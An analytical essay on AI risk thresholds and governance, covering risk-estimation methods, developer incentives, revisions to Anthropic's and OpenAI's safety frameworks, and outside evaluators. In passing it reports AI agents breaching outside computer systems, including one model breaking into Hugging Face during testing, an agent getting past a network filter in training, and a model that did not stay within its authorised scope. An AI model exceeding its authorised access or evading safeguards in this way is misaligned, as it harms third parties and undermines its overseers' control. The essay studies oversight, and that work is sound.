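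For a risk, an expert divides 100% between evidence that the event will happen (*C*), evidence that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). The measures are then:

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Suppose Heron's developer must decide whether the model has crossed its capability threshold, first with little evidence and then after a large trial. As in the earlier burden-of-proof example, safeguards would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm if the model has crossed the threshold. The other figures are invented.

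| | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Heron has crossed (Belief) | 3% | 15% |
| Evidence that it has not | 12% | 60% |
| Ignorance | 85% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 88% | 40% |
| Single probability | 20% | 20% |
| Expected harm that safeguards prevent, from Belief to Plausibility | $30 million to $880 million | $150 million to $400 million |

The single probability stays at 20%, so it doesn't show how much the developer has learned. If safeguards cost $20 million, they are worth buying at every point in both ranges, and the developer can act without waiting for the trial. If the only effective safeguard is shelving Heron at a cost of $300 million, a developer using the 20% figure alone would release it both times. But both ranges include $300 million, so the right decision depends on what the developer still does not know, and another trial may be worth paying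 for.

If the developer has to decide anyway, it must choose whether to act on Belief or on Plausibility. This is the earlier question of who bears the burden of proof. Lohn's measures make the choice explicit but don't determine which of the two the developer should act on.

Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Their combined Belief can range from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which method the analyst chose. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives about 4% for both measures. Yager's rule, another standard method, treats conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

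Both rules also assume that each expert brings separate evidence. In another of Lohn's examples, beliefs of 4.5% and 6% combine to almost 8% under that assumption. If the experts have assessed the same evidence, logarithmic pooling gives about 5%. This method is suitable for combining the estimates of most colleagues at one company.

Lohn accepts that the combination rules can give strange results and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practised more. The measures also still depend on the same expert judgement. The simplest way to use them is to add two questions to any survey, asking how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the answers could have separated people who had good evidence against automation from those who did not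 know.

### Counting the agent incidents of 2026

Lohn regards cyber intrusions as common enough to analyse with ordinary statistics. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaching outside organisations' computer systems. Analysts therefore no longer have to estimate the rate of such breaches from a record with no cases.

The incidents provide a base rate for unauthorised access by agents, a much narrower category than catastrophic cyber harm. In the grid attack example, a breach by an agent would be evidence about the break-in but not about the later steps. It would also be weak evidence about criminals who use a model as a tool, since those criminals have different targets and motives.

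The uplift formula does not work for these cases either, because the baseline is zero. Without AI agents there would be no breaches by AI agents, so the whole rate of such breaches counts as added risk.

To calculate that rate, analysts would first have to agree on what counts as one incident. Hundreds of agents that join the same attack share a cause, so counting each as a separate event would make the estimate look far more certain than it is. Analysts would also need to separate breaches during ordinary work from breaches during security tests, where a developer may have told the agents to attack something.

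They would then need to know how often agents had the opportunity to cause a breach. Suppose there were three breaches in a year during 30 million tasks with internet access. If the number of tasks grew tenfold and nothing else changed, they would expect about 30 breaches the next year. Developers have the records needed for this calculation, including records of attempts that their security controls blocked, which could count as near misses.

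Any list of incidents will miss some. If developers and victims searched independently, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate roughly how many. For example, if developers found eight breaches, victims found six, and four were on both lists, then developers found two-thirds of the victims' cases. If they also found two-thirds of all cases, the total would be 12, two more than the lists contain together. The estimate would be too low if victims learned of breaches mainly from developers, because the lists would then overlap more than independent lists would.

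Small counts also give imprecise estimates of how often incidents happen. Three incidents in a year are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. If the true average were three a year and a developer introduced new security controls, it would need a full year without an incident to have reasonably good evidence that the controls had helped, because an unchanged rate would produce such a year only 5% of the time. By then the developer would probably have replaced the models that the incident record covered.

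## Incentives and the record of changed thresholds

An AI developer has a large stake in its risk estimates, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product or make it more expensive to run. Missing records and shared blind spots would distort those estimates even without this stake.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company has a strong incentive to judge a risk acceptable if it measures the risk before choosing its limit. Fixing the limit first removes that incentive, they argue, but strengthens the incentive to estimate the risk as low, because the estimate then helps determine whether the product can go ahead.

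Suppose specialists estimate that Heron, the invented model, would raise the yearly risk of a major grid attack by 1.2 percentage points. If the company had no risk limit, executives could argue that better software justifies the added risk. A limit of one percentage point rules out that argument, but executives can still ask the specialists to re-examine one assumption after another until the estimate falls to 0.9. Each revision might be defensible, and the formal procedure would give the result what Koessler and colleagues call a "veneer of plausibility". They expect the temptation to push estimates down to be weaker, though still present, when a company uses its risk limit only to set capability thresholds, because the link between an estimate and a particular release is less obvious.

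### How a company's interests enter an estimate

The developer pays for a delay, while other people bear most of the harm from a wrong release. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost $20 million and prevented an expected $1 billion in harm were worth buying for society if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above 2%. If the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguards would save it $50 million if the model had crossed, so it would gain financially from buying them only if the chance was above 40%. If the only effective safeguard were shelving the model at a cost of $300 million, society would benefit from shelving it if the chance was above 30%, but the developer would lose money even if it were certain that the model had crossed.

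The choice of experts can change the result even when every expert answers honestly. Suppose ten specialists estimate that Heron would add 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 percentage points to the yearly risk. The median is 1.05, just over the limit. A manager who consults only the five least worried specialists, perhaps because they know the product best, gets a median of 0.6.

Whoever writes the question also influences how many specialists answer yes. A vague capability threshold might allow the writer to ask either whether Heron could replace a skilled attacker or whether it could halve the time such an attacker needs, and fewer specialists will say yes to the first question.

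Second opinions can also introduce bias if a developer seeks them only after unfavourable answers. With the errors assumed in the earlier calculation, one expert has a 38% chance of clearing a model whose true risk is twice the limit. If the developer consults a second, independent expert whenever the first puts the model over the limit, and accepts the second answer, that chance rises to 62%. The practice would look careful, and it would reduce the chance of wrongly restricting a model at half the limit from 38% to 15%. Anthropic's follow-up questions about Claude Opus 4.6 were similarly one-sided, since they went only to staff whose answers implied higher risk.

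### Anthropic's changes since 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a public changelog that goes back to September 2023. It lists changes to the company's tests, its thresholds and its obligations when a model becomes dangerous.

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months and establish a sixfold safety margin | Test after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective computation, and estimate the margin informally | Frequent tests left too little time to improve them, and the science could not support a precise margin |
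| May 2025 | The security standard explicitly excludes only insiders working for highly sophisticated states | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for states | Misuse was more likely to come from tricking a model than from stealing it |
| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promise to delay only in circumstances that depend on rivals | If one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |
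| April 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | The pace of progress in AI capabilities must double, whatever happens to researchers' productivity | Readers found the old wording unclear |
| May 2026 | "Significantly help" expert-backed teams build novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Replace a world-leading specialist in building novel weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 | The new wording better matches the danger that concerns the company |
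| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that merely offsets a slowdown in progress counts | It does not count | The threshold should capture the start of self-reinforcing progress |

The October 2024 changes followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had not fully followed its own rules. In its running list of updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of tests three days late and did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and relaxed both rules. The reasons were sensible, since a rushed test may be of little use, but a rule does little to restrain a company that relaxes it after failing to meet it.

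Anthropic changed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards. That argument may be right, but it also made a costly precaution easier to adopt.

### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A 2023 post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, said that the policy "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety work. The promise was never absolute, because Anthropic reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers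 did not make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with narrower ones. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, and only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

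Both promises depend on what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know. The change therefore moves the burden of proof. Doubt about the safeguards was a reason to stop under the old rule, but doubt about rivals can now mean that the promise to stop does not apply, although Anthropic could still choose to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. More powerful models had appeared before longer laboratory trials ended. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.

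Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more dangerous models would need. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to make compliance easy, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. It also conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then left out the entry-level threshold.

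That threshold gave Anthropic little reason to change the policy, though the timing looks suspicious. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, while the more demanding obligations came with higher thresholds. Anthropic had also already promised to publish similar reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite has said that, under those obligations, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a damaging halt. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. His account is rare first-hand evidence of the incentive that Koessler and colleagues predicted, though he gave it in defence of his own reform.

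thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what a good argument is. In his view, a company can always convince itself when enough depends on the answer. He also pointed out that cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons had disappeared from the policy. Six months later, OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, so at least one of these omissions concerned a serious danger.

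Disclosure partly replaces the old pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new Risk Reports let the company signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a warning may help governments act, but it does not require the company to hold back the model.

### New wording as models approached the thresholds

The February research threshold could be read as twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first interpretation in April. By October, its staff were reporting a twelvefold gain in productivity from its best internal model. If those reports were accurate, Anthropic would have been far over the threshold under the second interpretation. The choice was still reasonable, because such reports are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

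The baseline also changed. The February threshold compared progress with the pace of 2018–2024. By July, progress also had to be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic had seen, before AI contributed much, over at least three generations of models. If a capability index had risen by an average of 10 points a year in 2018–2024 but by 13 points a year in its fastest stretch, the threshold would have risen from 20 points a year to 26.

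Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after that date had already crossed the threshold. However, the new exclusion for AI that merely offsets a slowdown probably did not change whether Anthropic judged the threshold crossed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe in August that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so by its own estimate it would not have crossed the threshold even if such AI had counted.

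Other changes made the research threshold easier to cross. Anthropic added a test for whether its models could replace all its research staff, and it began to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Its November declaration relied on such expectations. The February wording concerned what a model could already do, so the company might not have declared a crossing under it.

The change to the novel weapons threshold also made it harder to cross in some cases and easier in others. A model that halved the time a team needed but could not replace a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaced the specialist in work on a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would have crossed the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater damage.

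In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called this change a clarification and said its past arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would still work. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and did not repeat the earlier analyses. Arguments that a model gave too little help should still work, since the new wording requires more help, but arguments that the damage would be too small might not. Neither the changelog nor the quoted passage explains how close any model was to either version of the threshold.

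### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made no allowance for rivals' releases. The April 2025 revision added the clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to such releases. Three months later, OpenAI made its precautionary decision about ChatGPT agent. The company does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

Koessler and colleagues warn against counting rivals' *expected* models, since each company may then act recklessly because it thinks the others will. OpenAI's clause is less prone to this because it requires a confirmed release, but Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead depends partly on which models its competitors will soon develop.

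OpenAI began its second revision even closer to a threshold. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and two weeks before confirming that Astra had reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had good reasons to rethink its rules, but without the new text nobody outside the company can tell whether the new rules will be stricter.

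### Learning or convenience

Anthropic and OpenAI may have learned that their early rules were badly designed, or they may have changed rules that were about to become burdensome. The timing of the changes is not enough to tell which, because people examine a threshold most closely when a model approaches it. They would therefore find real faults when a change was also most convenient.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because a company that was only correcting mistakes should find some rules too lax and others too strict. Since May 2025, Anthropic has mostly loosened its obligations to hold back or protect a dangerous model, and mostly tightened its obligations to disclose risks and accept review. For example, it dropped the pause pledge but began publishing Risk Reports and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. One would expect this pattern from a company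 that finds it easier to accept scrutiny than to delay its models.

The later changes to the research threshold look more like learning, since they made it easier to cross in some ways and harder in others, and Anthropic later declared that it had been crossed. For the pause pledge, learning and incentives overlap as explanations, because much of what Anthropic learned was how much it would lose by keeping the promise. The employee who led the rewrite had argued for it for about a year. That makes a last-minute attempt to avoid the pledge less likely, but the company could already foresee models that would cross the higher thresholds.

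When a developer changes a threshold, it could provide better evidence by assessing its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. Dated drafts would also show whether staff proposed a change before or after they saw a model's test results.

The most telling cases would be those in which a company has a lot to lose by admitting that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 is a weak test, because crossing the threshold no longer obliged it to stop. OpenAI's decision about Astra is a stronger test, because OpenAI had committed in its 2025 framework to halt at the Critical level, although it could end such a halt by specifying safeguards itself.

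Lower stakes may have made Anthropic more candid. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised two of the company's four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". Anthropic also admitted to the gap in its filters for dangerous requests, which affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because the company had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

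A stricter rule may therefore make a company less likely to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mandatory halt would prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, but the company would admit only one crossing in four. The rule would then prevent about 23% of the harm. A milder rule that prevented 40%, and for which the company admitted four crossings in five, would prevent 32%. The halt would prevent more harm than the milder rule if somebody other than the company determined whether the threshold had been crossed.

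### Costly restraint

Developers have also made decisions that a company concerned only with sales would probably have avoided. Early examples are the decisions to apply precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, although Anthropic says it could provide its safeguards at a reasonable cost. These cases show that a company will accept some expense when the evidence is unclear, but they don't show how much it would accept.

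Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed larger sacrifices in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them to selected partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

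He also said that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. The filters continue to put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a market that matters to it.

Calvin had pointed to contrary actions, including the dropped pledge and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's restraint was costly but thinks other considerations compelled it in several cases. Anthropic also chose the examples in Amodei's list, and outsiders cannot easily check what the company would have earned without that restraint.

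OpenAI's restraint in 2026 was costly too. Constantin reports that it paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% extra computation and made it mandatory for training its most capable models. For a run that would otherwise cost $500 million in computation, this would add $100 million.

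The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That could have been an honest mistake, but it also saved the company money, and the incentive theory predicts that errors that save money will be common.

In late September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Publicity alone does not easily explain why a company would give up the planned release of a flagship model.

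These decisions are strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept large costs, but weaker evidence that its thresholds restrain it. Most followed break-ins or other misbehaviour that the company could observe. The shelved model reportedly behaved unreliably, and the report did not mention a capability threshold. A company may respond well to an incident and still be slow to recognise a danger that has not yet caused one.

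### Reducing the pressure on estimates

Koessler and colleagues suggest involving more assessors, with diverse backgrounds and from outside the company. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, different people might estimate how much a model helps with planning, obtaining materials, production, and release.

Separate assessors would find it harder to steer the combined estimate below a limit, especially if they did not know the limit or one another's answers. But splitting the work would not remove a shared bias. If three assessors each underestimated the probability of their step by 20%, the combined estimate would be 49% too low. Koessler and colleagues provide no evidence that these procedures improve estimates, and nobody appears to have tested them on decisions about AI models.

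A company could also separate its estimators from the teams that build and sell its products, so that no estimator's bonus or promotion depended on a low risk estimate. This would protect the estimate better than the final decision. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders make that decision, and they are also responsible for commercial success.

Protections for dissent let specialists object when a decision goes against their judgement. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously and offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect reporters from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to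 stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure that lets staff make informal enquiries about possible violations.

Knowing how many reports staff made, and how many the company upheld, would help outsiders judge whether the system works. However, few reports could mean either that little was wrong or that staff were afraid to speak up.

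The protection also depends on having a clear rule to enforce. Under the old policy, an employee could report that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Anthropic now promises to explain its reasoning, not to reach a particular result, so an employee who only thinks a risk estimate is too low may have no violation to report. That employee can still criticise a draft Risk Report, and Anthropic must send internal feedback to its board and the Trust with the final version.

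## Who sets the acceptable level of risk and who reviews the judgement

An employee who disputes a risk estimate can see much of the evidence behind it, but members of the public usually cannot, and nobody asked them how much risk the company should accept. Researchers have surveyed experts about who should decide this, and aviation and nuclear regulators have made similar decisions for decades.

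### What 166 experts wanted

In September and October 2024, a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD surveyed experts about thresholds for advanced AI (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The team invited 379 people, and 166 took part. The respondents came from government, business, universities and civil society, and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

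| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The first statement, which is close to current practice, got the lowest rating in the survey. The highest rating (1.56) went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). For checking whether a model had crossed a threshold, respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79).

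Respondents were much less sure how to choose the limit. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) got similarly modest support. A strict rule against deploying any model over the limit averaged exactly zero, mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates.

Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were less keen on outside involvement. They gave an average of 0.5 to the statement that companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, against 1.3 for everyone else. They were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit, while the others favoured it.

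None of the survey's 13 questions asked how much risk is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable.

In a public consultation open from July to October 2024, only 45 people answered in their own words. Twelve of them stressed the need for expert assessment when setting thresholds, and eight wanted the public consulted. One doubted that risk thresholds could work, because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

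Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave the estimate of a model's risk to specialists, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide how much risk is acceptable. People do not need to understand malware to have a view on how much risk to their electricity supply is worth taking for better software.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

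American and European guidance for certifying airliners limits the chance of each kind of catastrophic system failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. New designs were to do no worse, so regulators allowed one accident per ten million hours from all system faults together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

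The value choice in this calculation is that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. An AI developer can't copy the calculation directly, because there is no comparable record of catastrophes to start from and nobody can list all the ways a model might contribute to one.

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two thresholds for the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill any given person outside it. It normally considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and it asks operators to do little more once the risk is below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The experts in the survey supported a similar arrangement for AI but thought that limits from other industries might not fit.

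These figures came out of the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, which recommended in 1987 that the government's safety body publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could comment on them. The upper figure was roughly the yearly chance of dying in a road accident at the time.

A limit on each person's risk can still be a poor way to limit the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 1% of Britain's 70 million people and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Each person's annual risk would be 1 in a million, the regulator's lower figure, yet the epidemic would kill 700,000 people. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the regulator has separate figures of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The epidemic's probability would be ten times the higher figure. A public body setting a limit for AI would therefore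 have to decide whether to limit the risk to each person or the chance of a disaster.

### How American regulators came to use expert judgement

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate the risk from nuclear power stations. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen started from faults such as a broken pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. Where they had no failure records, they used engineers' judgement. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

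A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had ranked small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The accident made the method look useful, even though the commission had just withdrawn its support for the study's headline number.

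The commission later used such estimates more carefully. In 1986, it adopted a goal that a power station should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. For a study of five reactors, completed in 1990, it convened panels of specialists, trained them in probability, and had them record their estimates and their reasons. It did so after reviewers criticised how an earlier draft had used experts.

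AI developers could copy several parts of this history, including the outside review that found the ranges too narrow. But attackers change their plans when a safeguard blocks them, which valves and pumps cannot do. A reactor also runs for decades on much the same design. The commission took 15 years to get from its first study to a well-documented use of expert panels, whereas an AI company replaces its models within months.

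The commission also had the legal power to refuse a licence if it didn't believe an operator's estimate. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their estimates are good enough.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that AI companies cannot wait for methods as mature as the nuclear industry's, which could take decades to develop. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compares the companies' early frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour than on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they list as open.

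That is a reasonable way to start. But the American nuclear risk estimates improved partly because a reviewer could embarrass the body that had published them, and AI companies have only recently begun to allow similar review.

### Review by invitation

A company's own staff and board members are the first people who can challenge its judgement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can question an estimate, a threshold or a planned release, and can see evidence that outsiders cannot. Neither company appears to publish how often these bodies have disagreed with its executives, so their influence is hard to assess.

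METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was an early attempt at a detailed outside check. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff, not the raw responses. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about the report.

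METR was free to challenge the estimate and did so, writing that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the Risk Report. It published its original review alongside the updated one and advised people to read the original, so readers can see what Anthropic got wrong the first time.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low", and METR agreed in its review, but neither had a numerical limit to compare the estimate with. METR could say that the argument for the rating was weak, but not whether the public should accept a risk of that size.

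The arrangement also relied on trust. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR had said that it had to assume the company answered many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them. A reviewer who sees only a summary may miss false or selective statements, even though they can spot a bad inference.

### Evaluators inside the companies

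Anthropic gave METR much closer access in October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and they generally cannot see the models' architecture.

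Anthropic has no veto over what this team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

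METR is in the top tier of a three-tier system, and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped compare OpenAI's o3 with virologists, is in the lowest. OpenAI followed on 16 November with its own agreements with METR and three other groups, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers.

| Reviewer | Access | Control over publication |
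|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of employees | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some information from staff |

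The rule about staff matters because much of a company's reasoning is never written down. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

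Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a month. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI holds the only logs and will not confirm the account, readers will learn only that Apollo could not publish something.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for choosing which staff Apollo can interview and, in many cases, approving the research teams' members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who praised the choice of reviewers, also concluded that the terms fall short. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access.

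OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they have asked reviewers to examine. Apollo will test four claims behind a risk estimate at OpenAI, including whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would detect a model reasoning about doing so. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader because it lets METR publish its own assessment of the level of risk, but METR cannot change a threshold or stop a release.

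Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish its findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. A reviewer that relies on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

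METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents colleagues with relevant knowledge from catching the team's mistakes.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's research pace under an older agreement, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Outside review can replace trust in a company with trust in its reviewer, which is an improvement if the reviewer is more independent, but the public still cannot check the estimate when the review is redacted.

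### What the law lets officials question

By the end of 2026, the European Union had given officials the most power to question a developer's risk estimate. Companies that follow its code of practice must define and justify criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. These are usually measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, in numbers or in words, and then apply their criteria with a safety margin.

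Under this code, the developer of Heron, the invented model, could still choose its own limit, whether one percentage point or three, but it would have to explain that choice to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Officials can therefore challenge a company's risk estimate and its reasons for the threshold, as well as its paperwork. They have had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to know how far they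 will replace a company's judgement with their own.

California's Senate Bill 53 leaves more decisions to the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains which thresholds they use, how they assess their models against them, and how they use outside assessors. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* noted when the bill was before the legislature.

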